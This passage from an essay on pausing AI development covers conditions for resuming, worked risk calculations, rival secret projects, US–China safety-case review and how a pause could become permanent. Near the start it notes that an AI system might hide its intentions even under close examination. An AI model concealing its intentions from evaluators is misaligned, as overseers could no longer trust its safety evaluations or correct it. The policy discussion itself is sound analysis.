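PauseAI also says development should resume when it is possible to build provably safe AI. That is a stricter test, because experts can agree on strong evidence without proof. One contributor to the 2023 pause debate doubted that developers could meet it within decades, since an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination. PauseAI's proposal would let regulators approve certain training runs so that researchers can learn from larger systems. In practice this is close to the step-by-step approval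 Carlsmith prefers.

Developers would have to meet the standards again at each new level of capability, so a mistaken approval would release only one more generation of models. Bostrom thinks such rules may be better than an outright ban in theory but would be hard to write precisely enough. They can also go out of date. For example, PauseAI's proposed restrictions cover any model expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities, a level that ordinary commercial models passed long ago.

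Carlsmith wants regulators to keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks. He objects to advocates who would wait for formal proof or near-universal agreement. He also objects to those who consider a pause worthwhile even when the risk from misalignment is 1 per cent or less, without asking how fast that risk is falling.

Suppose the risk from misalignment starts at 1 per cent and halves with each year of waiting, while background risk is again 0.1 per cent a year. The third year of waiting lowers the misalignment risk by 0.125 percentage points, so it is just worthwhile. The fourth lowers it by only about 0.06 points, so developers should proceed after three years. If the law required a misalignment risk below 0.01 per cent, they would have to wait seven years. The last four years would remove about 0.12 points of misalignment risk but add 0.4 points of background risk.

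No regulator can measure risks this small, and a system that seems to carry a 1 per cent risk might really carry a 5 per cent risk, so some margin for error is reasonable. But a rule that counts only the risk of proceeding will make a pause last too long.

The standards may also have to change if secret projects are catching up. Suppose an approved developer could reduce its risk of catastrophe from 5 to 3 per cent by waiting a year, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a secret project with a 50 per cent risk would finish first. The average risk after waiting is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 50, or 7.7 per cent, which is higher than the 5 per cent risk of going ahead now. Waiting reduces the risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 4 per cent. But if the standards can change for this reason, a company impatient to resume would gain by exaggerating what its rivals were doing in secret.

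### Why rivals find it hard to approve each other's models

Before approving a new model, a regulator needs a safety case, which is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the developer can build and use the model safely. Within one country, this can work much as it does in other industries. A company gives the regulator confidential information about its methods, and the regulator keeps it from competitors, so the companies can stay separate and keep competing.

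Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between the United States and China, even if both wanted it to work. An international body might need to see an American company's most valuable algorithms to judge its safety case. If some of the body's staff came from China, or might secretly work for it, the US government would assume that everything they saw would leak. China would have the same worry about its own methods.

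A leak would also shorten the pause. An evader with a tenth of the frontier's computing power would need about 68 months to catch up if algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year. If a safety inspection of another project leaked a method that made training three times as efficient, the evader would need about 36 months.

If the rivals shared all their methods from the start, there would be nothing left to steal, but the leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms, which it could keep if everyone stopped where they were. Carlsmith expects national security officials to resist this strongly. A country strong enough to impose a pause could avoid the problem by not letting its adversaries judge its safety cases, but this would concentrate power in that country.

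He hopes there are options in between, such as more neutral evaluators or AI tools that check a safety case without revealing the methods behind it. Both countries would have to trust such a tool, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it. Sharing safety research should be easier than sharing safety cases, because countries could publish many findings without revealing how they train their best models.

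Even perfect secrecy would not make the evaluators neutral. If approval allowed an American company to move ahead, China would have a reason to reject a sound safety case, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese company. The countries could agree to approve new capability levels for everyone at once, but the leader would then have to wait for its rivals to meet the standard or help them meet it.

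### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Bostrom describes how a pause might continue indefinitely without anyone choosing to make it permanent. People often give far more weight to immediate downsides than to distant ones. A swimmer who has decided to enter cold water may hesitate at the edge, then hesitate again a minute later. Leaders might likewise sincerely plan to launch superintelligence next year, but postpone it each time the date arrives.

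Leaders could also keep postponing without this inconsistency. They are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they personally lose little by waiting. By the time they are old, younger leaders may have replaced them and have the same reason to wait. If governments were 90 per cent likely to renew a one-year pause each time it expired, the pause would last ten years on average.

Competition makes a pause less likely to become permanent, so the danger depends on who is pausing. A leading developer's pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement against AI than from a technical decision by officials. The danger is greatest under a tightly enforced global ban, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

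A temporary ban may also be hard to end for political reasons. AI Impacts points out that the coalition that won the ban will probably still exist when the ban is due to end, while the industry that opposed it may have lost money and influence. This applies less to a pause on training alone, because AI companies could keep earning money from their existing products and spend some of it on lobbying.

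The contributor to the 2023 debate who doubted that developers could prove safety put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. They defined this as restrictions with no fixed end that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. In 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. American law still allows new reactors, but strict regulation has helped to keep capacity nearly flat since 1990. Bans on human cloning have also lasted, although governments soon lifted restrictions on several other kinds of biological research.

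On this view, overhang can prolong a pause. As chips and algorithms build up, restarting becomes more frightening, so governments extend the pause and the overhang grows further. Lifting the pause in steps would weaken this cycle.

The same contributor thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because training would become so cheap and the rewards for cheating so large. This makes an indefinite pause seem worse, but also less likely. Carlsmith's view that enforcement will be too imperfect for a permanent ban also suggests that an indefinite pause is unlikely. A pause of 10 or 20 years is easier to imagine than a permanent one, and it could still be far longer than safety research needed.

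An advocate of stopping AI development thinks people can stop first and settle the conditions for resuming afterwards, just as the owner of a burning house puts out the fire before working out how it started or whether to use the stove again. This advocate wants the public to have time to learn about AI and a say in what happens next. The pause could also allow time for wider reforms, such as a right to appeal to a human when a computer makes an important decision about someone.

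Leaving the conditions open could make a pause easier to start, because people who disagree about AI's future could still agree to stop. But Carlsmith suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a pause with no serious plan for approving further development. He accepts, though, that a complete stop is simpler and might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme.

The fire comparison is more convincing for an emergency pause than for one that governments have spent years negotiating, since they would have had time to discuss how it should end. Even if they left the safety standards for later, they would need to agree at the start on who would set them and what would happen if the talks failed. If the pause continued by default, its supporters could make it permanent by refusing to agree on standards. If it ended by default, a country that wanted to resume could stall until the deadline.
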